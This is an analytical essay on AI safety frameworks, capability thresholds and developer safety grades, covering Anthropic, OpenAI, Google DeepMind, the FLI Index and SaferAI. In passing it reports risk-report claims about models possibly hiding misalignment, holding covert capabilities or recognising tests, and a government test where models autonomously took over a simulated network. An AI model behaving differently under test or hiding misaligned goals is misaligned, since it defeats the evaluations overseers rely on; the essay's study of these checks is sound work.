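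Karnofsky defends dropping the commitment by arguing that it was never a good idea. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, the world might be no safer. A pause in the zone of ambiguity would probably look like a false alarm, because Anthropic couldn't prove that its models were dangerous. He also doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy, and thinks it is better to admit this early than to abandon the promise when it first becomes inconvenient. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a severe self-imposed penalty.

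Williams and Freund accept much of this. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They grew more positive about the new version as they studied it, and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep.

The argument about honesty explains why the penalty for crossing a line should not be ruinous, but not why it should be so small. Williams and Freund suggest milder commitments that Anthropic could have made, such as requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability or guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Either would have attached a consequence to the threshold without making employees afraid to report that a model had crossed it.

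Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. Since version 3.1, the policy has also made clear that the company may pause for other reasons.

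### Arguments in place of lists

Version 3.4 still has capability thresholds. The four thresholds cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. The policy no longer has a fixed list of controls for each future level, which Anthropic found "overly rigid". "ASL-3" is still the name for protections that already exist.

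At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" about a specific danger. For known weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. According to the policy, this will probably require restrictions that are hard to get around and precautions against opportunistic theft, but a developer could use other measures that achieve the same result.

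Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. The part about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four further claims support this second claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models and tests of their behaviour. The report also discusses limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

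Readers learn much more from an argument in this form than from a level. They can reject one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. They also need to know how the claims combine. If a conclusion requires four independent claims to be true and each is 90% likely, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. Words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" make that calculation hard.

METR tested the approach when it examined Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In May METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outsiders found a fault in the reasoning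 and the company responded, which a label alone would not have allowed. However, an unfavourable review has no automatic consequence under the policy, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one.

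### A threshold that keeps changing

The automated-research threshold is meant to identify the point when AI systems start to dramatically speed up their own improvement. Anthropic has reworded this threshold repeatedly.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two thresholds: a model can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
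| 3.0 (February 2026) | One threshold: a model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The doubling applies to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Overall progress must actually double; offsetting a slowdown doesn't count |

The April change makes a large difference. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which has to happen in a single year to count as a doubling. If AI doubles the pace of efficiency research while computing power still triples, efficiency improves ninefold and the combined gain is 27-fold. That equals a year and a half of normal progress, so it doesn't meet the threshold. Efficiency research would have to go three times as fast to reach 81-fold.

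The July change concerns what the pace of progress is compared with. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and that help from AI brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but an outsider would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the trend might continue rather than speed up. That fits the threshold's purpose, but it also means that the same models, doing the same work, could meet the threshold under one reading and not under the next. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

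Anthropic will now also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Within weeks, Anthropic had another borderline case. In August 2026 it reported that the pace of progress had not doubled, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figure behind the disagreement, an acceleration of 1.97 against a cut-off of 2, which METR calculated from Anthropic's private numbers. Most of the relevant researchers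 at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

A difference of 0.03 means little when the measurement is so uncertain. In a separate study of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which is not quite the comparison in Anthropic's policy. Even so, with an estimate close to 2 and so wide an interval, the odds that Anthropic is over the threshold are not far from even. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a firmer conclusion from the same study, judging that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and was giving her own opinion.

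Outsiders can't easily resolve the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. As Zinner explains, it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". Including expected doublings is reasonable because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and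 the filing does not give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and did not consider that the model met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the company's progress. But compulsory outside review depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold, and it isn't obvious that a determination about future models is enough to require one.

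Under the old policy, a declaration like this could have led to a pause. Under version 3.4, it commits Anthropic to measures such as keeping complete logs of its AI development, running ambitious security projects and searching systematically for signs of misaligned behaviour in its models. Twenty days later, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pausing AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for slowing down, with legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. The policy doesn't automatically halt releases at this threshold, so reaching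 it can't alone explain the decision to stop them.

### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model's worst rating became its overall rating. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was Low in three areas but Medium overall because of a borderline result on persuasion.

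These ratings could take safeguards into account. OpenAI's rules required a model to be rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place before release, and High or lower with them in place for development to continue. A Medium rating could therefore describe either a fairly weak model or a stronger one with good safeguards. Readers needed the model's separate rating without safeguards to know what it could do if they failed.

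In April 2025 OpenAI changed its levels to describe capability and began assessing its safeguards separately. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions, and kept High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked areas, which became biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

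The new scheme still has three classes, because a model can also be below High. If models were spread evenly across the levels, going from four classes to three would reduce the share of variance that a label explains from 86% to 79%. The change had little effect on OpenAI's own decisions, because none depended on whether a model was rated Low or Medium. But people outside the company lost a public sign that a model was getting closer to High.

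Borderline cases still arose with fewer boundaries between levels. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made much the same decision two months earlier. OpenAI applied the same reasoning in 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity.

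In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity. That level concerns a model's ability to attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI classified the model as Critical in September.

The new Critical rating meant that safeguards had to be in place before release, because a model can cause harm earlier if someone steals it or if it acts on its own inside the company. The April 2025 version of the framework also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for this level. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the rating did not permanently keep the Astra models off the market.

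In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, never did. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Its testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how much harm the public versions are likely to cause.

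The boundary between High and Critical now has stronger evidence behind it than the boundary below High had for GPT-5.3-Codex. In outside tests, an older model without the High label had matched or beaten GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute's result still doesn't show that Astra is a different type of model, because steady progress on each step of a long attack can look like a jump.

### Google DeepMind's earlier warning

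Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. From the beginning, the company combined them with tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert for cybersecurity in 2025, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

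In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones, so a model that is becoming dangerous now reaches a named level before a critical one. Unlike an alert, which is the result of a particular test, a level describes something a model can do, so the company can replace the test and keep the level.

An earlier level makes a company less likely to overlook a model that has reached the critical level. Suppose the critical level is at a score of 2 and the earlier one at 1.4, on a test with an error of 0.3. A model with a true score of 2.1 has a 37% chance of scoring below 2, so a company using only the critical level would often miss it. The model has only a 1% chance of scoring below 1.4, so a company that also used the earlier level would almost always at least know that the model deserved a closer look.

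The earlier level produces more false alarms. A model with a true score of 1.5 is well short of critical and has only a 5% chance of scoring above 2, but it has a 63% chance of scoring above 1.4. That is acceptable if reaching the earlier level leads to more testing, which is a small burden compared with a delayed release. If the company attached heavy duties to the earlier level, the same arguments about borderline models would arise sooner.

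### Precision and enforceability

OpenAI's two levels are the easiest to enforce. Each is tied to a decision, so an outsider can ask whether OpenAI had safeguards ready before it released a High model. The difficulty is that OpenAI classifies its own models. The levels are also imprecise. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High despite a large difference in skill, and a model rated High as a precaution looks the same as one proven to be High unless OpenAI explains the difference. Removing levels can't solve this, because some models will still be close to each remaining cut-off.

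Google DeepMind's earlier level adds information and gives the company time to prepare before a critical level makes safeguards urgent, but it does not make the critical level any clearer. How enforceable the earlier level is depends on what the company must do when a model reaches it. A duty to run further tests within 30 days, for example, would be simple to check, unlike a duty to "monitor". People may also stop paying attention to the earlier level if most new models reach it.

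Anthropic's arguments can be the most precise of the three, since the company can explain in them how a danger would arise, which safeguards would stop it and how sure it is of each step. They are also the hardest to enforce, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is "strong", as METR and Anthropic did, whereas an inspector can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to a model's weights. Anthropic also still needs a cut-off for when a stronger argument is due. For automated research, that can depend on whether it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress.

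The wording of a framework can also have legal effects. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises specific controls gives the state more to enforce than one that promises good reasoning. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which lets it revise its voluntary policy without changing what it has promised regulators.

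## Grades and scores for AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide which capability level their own models have reached, while outside organisations have begun to grade the companies. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth edition of the Index.

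### How the Index produces a letter

The Index covers nine developers and 37 indicators, each of which is a single practice or result, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. FLI sorts the indicators into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9), which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4), meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
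- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

FLI's staff gather evidence from company documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain they are assigned. They grade against absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), adding about 0.3 for a plus and subtracting about 0.3 for a minus. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

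Because the domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, an indicator in a smaller domain counts for more. If an expert counts all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators affects the total two and a half times as much as each of the ten information-sharing indicators.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
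|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
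| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

The overall letter grades are consistent with rounding down, where a company gets a C+ only if it scores at least 2.3. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and 2.28 in a newer report seven months later, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C. One passage of the newer report still lists the grade as C+.

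If FLI had rounded scores to the nearest letter, six of the nine grades would have been higher. Anthropic would have a B-, and only Mistral would have an F. FLI made the three failing grades a key finding because they went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, but that pattern depends on its rounding rule.

### How much the graders disagree

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential and publishes no measure of their spread, so readers can't tell whether a C means every expert gave a C or half gave a B and half gave a D.

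Suppose five experts grade each domain, and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the scale. The standard error of a domain score is then 0.7 ÷ √5, or 0.31. The average of six domains has a standard error of 0.31 ÷ √6, or 0.13, if the errors are independent. If OpenAI's true score were 2.28, a new panel would have a 44% chance of giving it a C+. The error would be larger if experts who are harsh in one domain are harsh in all of them, though harshness towards every company would affect the letter grades more than the ranking.

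Comparisons over time have the same problem. Between the last two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and FLI added indicators for safety incidents and military use. A small change in a company's score could come from any of these.

### Scores for written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management. Each framework gets a score from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard) on 65 criteria, which are taken from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria have different weights and fall under four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

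One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores. They discussed the scores until little disagreement remained, so the final numbers don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first. But readers can check the quotation and reasoning published for every score.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score just over 50%. G42 came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which the researchers disclose, and this is a reason to treat that score with some caution.

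Five of the twelve companies are also in the Index:

| Developer | Written policy, SaferAI | Index, safety frameworks, December 2025 | Index, overall, December 2025 | Index, overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | 1.17 | 0.65 |

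FLI and Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they disagree about Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments, while other assessments include evidence such as safety research. Meta describes in detail how a catastrophe could happen, whereas Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something. The difference in evidence explains the difference in overall rank, but less of the difference in the safety frameworks domain. FLI's experts also judged published frameworks in that domain, under the same four headings, and gave Google DeepMind the same letter grade as Anthropic, so competent graders can evidently reach different conclusions from similar documents.

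SaferAI scores companies on their written policies rather than their conduct. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally publish them. A company with careful staff but a vague policy would score too low. SaferAI also credits a company for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

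The Index includes more evidence of conduct, but most of it comes from public information, and FLI can't verify what companies say about themselves. One of the indicators is whether a company answers FLI's questionnaire. xAI stopped answering in 2026, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D, although other evidence may have contributed. A newer tracker instead rates how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the tracker found large differences between models, with openly downloadable ones doing worst.

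### Whether the order survives new weights

SaferAI gives Anthropic and OpenAI almost the same total score, but their strengths differ. A reader who thinks a company must understand a danger before it can control it might double the weight of risk identification and risk analysis, while one more worried about commercial pressure might double the weight of governance.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
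| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Total, equal weights** | 34% | 33% |
| **Total, identification and analysis doubled** | 31% | 32% |
| **Total, governance doubled** | 37% | 34% |

The first alternative weighting puts OpenAI ahead, and the second triples Anthropic's lead. Neither weighting is wrong, so SaferAI's scores don't establish which company has the better policy overall. By SaferAI's criteria, OpenAI's policy is better at identifying risks and Anthropic's is better on governance. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

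The Index is harder to test because FLI publishes domain results only as letters. Even so, the letters are enough to reverse one pair. In December 2025 xAI was ahead of Meta by 1.17 to 1.10, but it had an F for current harms, which means less than 0.7, while Meta had a D+, or at least 1.3. If current harms counted double, the totals would be:

xAI: at most (6 × 1.17 + 0.7) ÷ 7 = 1.10

Meta: at least (6 × 1.10 + 1.3) ÷ 7 = 1.13

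Meta would overtake xAI regardless of the exact domain scores. Readers who care most about harm that has already happened would have good reason to prefer this weighting.

The order of the top four developers in the July 2026 ranking is much more robust, because no set of weights applied to their letter grades can reverse it. In all six domains, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's.

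Averaging also lets Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offset its D+ for existential safety. If FLI graded each company by its weakest domain, much as OpenAI requires a model to pass every cybersecurity test, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

### Responsible and reckless developers

Responsible and reckless AI developers would be distinct types only if few companies fell in between and most kept their place over time. People often talk as if there were two such types, and in December 2025 FLI wrote of "a clear divide" between the top three companies and the rest. The idea is somewhat plausible, because leaders who take safety seriously may hire safety staff, invite outside testers and publish more, which would raise their company's grades in several domains together.

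The largest gap in the July 2026 scores is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Gaps also appear by chance. If nine scores are scattered evenly at random between a fixed highest and lowest value, the largest of the eight gaps will on average be:

range × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ÷ 8

The range is 2.33, so the formula gives 0.79, which is more than the actual gap. The December 2025 gap was larger, at 0.91 among eight companies, and random scores would produce one that large only about 7% of the time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), however, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI (0.54) was about as wide as the one between Google DeepMind and xAI (0.53), so that edition would have supported dividing the companies into three groups as well as two.

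Companies' grades also change over time. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year. In the first edition, in 2024, Meta had an F and xAI a D-, according to the United Nations University. By July 2026, Meta had a D+ and xAI an F. These changes could reflect real reforms, new graders or new indicators, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

More data of this kind would not settle the question. A taxometric study needs about 300 cases, but in December 2025 METR counted only twelve companies with a published safety policy. The four editions of the Index contain 30 overall grades, but most are repeat grades for the same few companies. More editions would add little, because the policies change within months and an old grade may no longer describe the company. FLI also chooses companies mainly for the capability of their models and includes at least one from each of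 three continents, so a gap in its scores might not exist among developers in general.

Some narrower divisions are real, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. Four of the nine haven't. This is easy to check and useful to a regulator, but it is a weak indicator of quality. xAI has a framework and got a D in that domain, only one step above Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have none.

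### One grade or six

FLI gives an overall grade to attract attention and create what it calls "reputational pressure". A letter grade suits that purpose because most people know letter grades from school. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first with only a C+, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) joked that companies wouldn't want to stick the report card on the fridge. Few journalists would have written about 37 separate indicators. A single grade also lets a job applicant or an investor compare nine companies in seconds.

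The evidence that this pressure works is mixed. In December 2025 FLI advised Meta to answer its questionnaire, and Meta did so for the next edition, rising from sixth place to fourth. But xAI stopped answering in the same period, and FLI repeated its advice that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds. Four of the leading companies also weakened their promises to pause. California's SB 53 took effect between the two editions and may have influenced even Meta's improvement more than its grade did.

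The overall grade can also stay almost the same when the domain grades change. Anthropic's overall score moved by only 0.01 between the last two editions, yet all six of its domain grades changed. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four rose. A customer worried about how Anthropic tests its models would want to know that its risk assessment grade fell, but couldn't tell from the overall grade.

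Domain scores are also more useful for decisions, because readers differ in which domains matter to them. A government choosing which companies to audit may care most about governance, while a school choosing a chatbot may care most about current harms. Each could apply its own weights if FLI published the domain scores as numbers.

For each domain, FLI could publish the average grade, the number of graders and the standard deviation without revealing who gave which grade. It could keep the overall letter grade for headlines and print a margin of error beside it. Readers would then see that the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to rank them, and could judge whether OpenAI's drop in grade was meaningful.

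## Reasons to keep cut-offs, and schemes that combine scores with tiers

Much of the evidence so far counts against sharp categories. A law or company policy may still work better with a cut-off, because the people who follow and enforce it have limited time, incomplete information and interests of their own.

### What a fixed line is good for

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 90 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "drive no faster than is reasonable". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to choose the right speed in advance. They usually take less work to use, because drivers don't have to guess what a court will think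 and the court doesn't have to decide what was reasonable in each case.

The better choice therefore depends partly on how many cases there will be. Suppose a precise rule for AI models would cost a regulator $10 million in studies to write and $20,000 per model to apply. A general standard, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, would cost $1 million to write and $200,000 per model to apply. The two cost the same at 50 models. For the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 10^25 FLOP, the rule would cost $13.3 million and the standard $34 million. For only two models, the standard would be far cheaper. If AI changes so fast that the regulator has to repeat the studies every year, the rule pays off only with more than 50 new models a year.

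Rules can also change behaviour more effectively. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. A developer that intends to train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP can tell before training starts that the model will fall below California's threshold. It can't be nearly as sure what a court will consider reasonable two years later.

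Outsiders can also check a measurable cut-off if they have access to the records. A clear cut-off is hard to dispute as well. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always find a reason why its precautions are reasonable, but it will struggle to deny that 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds a cut-off of 10^26. The pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic concerned capability thresholds, where staff had to use judgement. Putting a number in the definition does not solve this problem if nobody can measure the quantity well, as the dispute over an acceleration of 1.97 against a cut-off of 2 showed.

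A simple rule covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, and a more detailed rule can reduce both errors. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can therefore be complicated, like a tax formula with twenty terms, and a standard can be simple, like "be careful".

This distinction weakens the case for cut-offs, because most of the advantages above apply to rules in general. A published formula that raised a developer's duties gradually with training compute would be as predictable and easy to check as a cut-off. A cut-off is simpler, since it takes only one comparison, and it suits decisions with only two options.

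### The case for consequences that vary by degree

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in what someone does brings a gradual change in the legal result, and "bumpy" if it doesn't. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch. He accepts that the law must draw lines but argues that they "need not have such dramatic effects". Someone who barely crosses the line into crime could get a punishment that reflects how little they crossed it.

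Bumpy laws are common. Shaviro (2010), a tax scholar's blog post, points out that an investment with mixed features counts as either 100% debt or 0% debt for tax purposes, so a tiny change to its terms can change its whole tax treatment. Negligence law is also bumpy, because taking slightly too little care makes a person liable. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of American drug sentencing, in which it says 500 grams of cocaine carries a mandatory minimum sentence and 499 grams does not. It recommends replacing such brackets with formulas.

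However, some responses can't vary by degree. One reader of *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* replied that the police can't pull a driver "90% over". On the theoretical side, Rasmusen (1995) warns in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* that the intuition in favour of smooth penalties is "not always correct".

Some decisions in AI policy are all or nothing, such as whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back. A company can adjust others by degree, including how many hours it spends on testing, how often outsiders audit it and how many customers get a new model in the first week. Kolber's argument applies to these adjustable duties. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is almost the same as one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, so it is hard to justify demanding a full set of reports for one and none for the other.

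Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, also complains that scholars argue about how to classify conduct without making clear what should follow from the classification, which makes it hard to tell whether they really disagree. Arguments about whether a model "is" High have the same problem. Two experts might agree that a model needs closer monitoring but not a delayed release, yet disagree about whether it is High because they attach different consequences to the word. It would be more useful to ask whether the model needs closer monitoring.

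### How people behave at a cut-off

Economists use the term "notch" for an income level at which a person's tax bill suddenly jumps. In 2013 Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem published a study of Pakistan's income tax, under which crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. Many taxpayers reported incomes just below a notch, but most of those just above one stayed there, even though they would have been better off earning less. A sharp boundary can therefore distort behaviour even if most people near it don't respond.

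Companies do something similar with staff numbers. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms above the threshold. They estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures measure the total cost of the regulations, so phasing in the same laws gradually as firms grow would not save all of it.

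Suppose that crossing a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs a developer $5 million in extra duties. Near the developer's ideal model size, the profit it loses by using less compute grows with the square of the reduction. If using 1% less compute than planned costs $20,000, using 10% less costs $2 million and 15.8% less costs $5 million. Any developer that would otherwise have used between 1 × 10^26 and about 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP could then save money by staying just under the threshold. The public would lose oversight of models that are only slightly less capable than planned.

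*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) predicts that AI companies will split up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid thresholds. The argument is plausible, and the European Commission's draft guidelines on treating split products as one system address the same tactic. But the paper offers no data on what developers have done.

Anthropic's case comes closer to evidence. Besides the pressure that Karnofsky described, most of the company's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 threshold. That would fit deliberate avoidance, but more efficient training is enough to explain it. Kaplan also did not reveal how close the models were to the threshold, which matters because clustering would mean unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above it.

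Public estimates of compute are too rough to reveal such a pattern. Nesov's estimate for one group of Claude models changed by a factor of four, while the range of affected models in the example above is only 19% wide. Regulators who receive the developers' own figures could test for it by comparing the distribution of training compute before and after a law took effect.

### One high score or an average

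Some recent schemes score a system on several dimensions before assigning it a tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes one for AI agents that organisations build for their own use. An assessor scores the agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including how much human supervision it has, what it is allowed to do, how sensitive its data are and whether people can undo its actions. The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user can only watch.

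The scores lead to one of three tiers:

- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also raise a borderline case from Low to Medium.
- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. It reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and pays refunds of up to £50 by itself. The agent is L4 because larger refunds need an employee's approval. It scores 3 for action authority, because it can carry out transactions, and 2 for both supervision and data sensitivity. It works inside one system, keeps no memory between customers and scores 1 on the other nine dimensions. The total is 16, and the average is 1.33.

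Under ARC, the single 3 puts the agent in the High tier, though its average alone would make it Low. The recommended controls for High include outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval. The table compares the agent with the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score. ARC sets no average at which High begins, so the last column can only separate Low from everything above it.

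| Agent | Highest score | Average | ARC tier | By average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent (invented) | 3 | 1.33 | High | Low |
| Decision support | 3 | 1.42 | High | Low |
| Transaction agent | 2 | 1.25 | Medium | Low |
| Knowledge assistant | 2 | 1.17 | Medium | Low |
| Code autocomplete | 2 | 1.17 | Medium | Low |
| Physical agent, such as a robot | 3 | 1.92 | High | Medium or High |
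| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | High | Medium or High |
| Autonomous agent | 3 | 2.33 | High | Medium or High |

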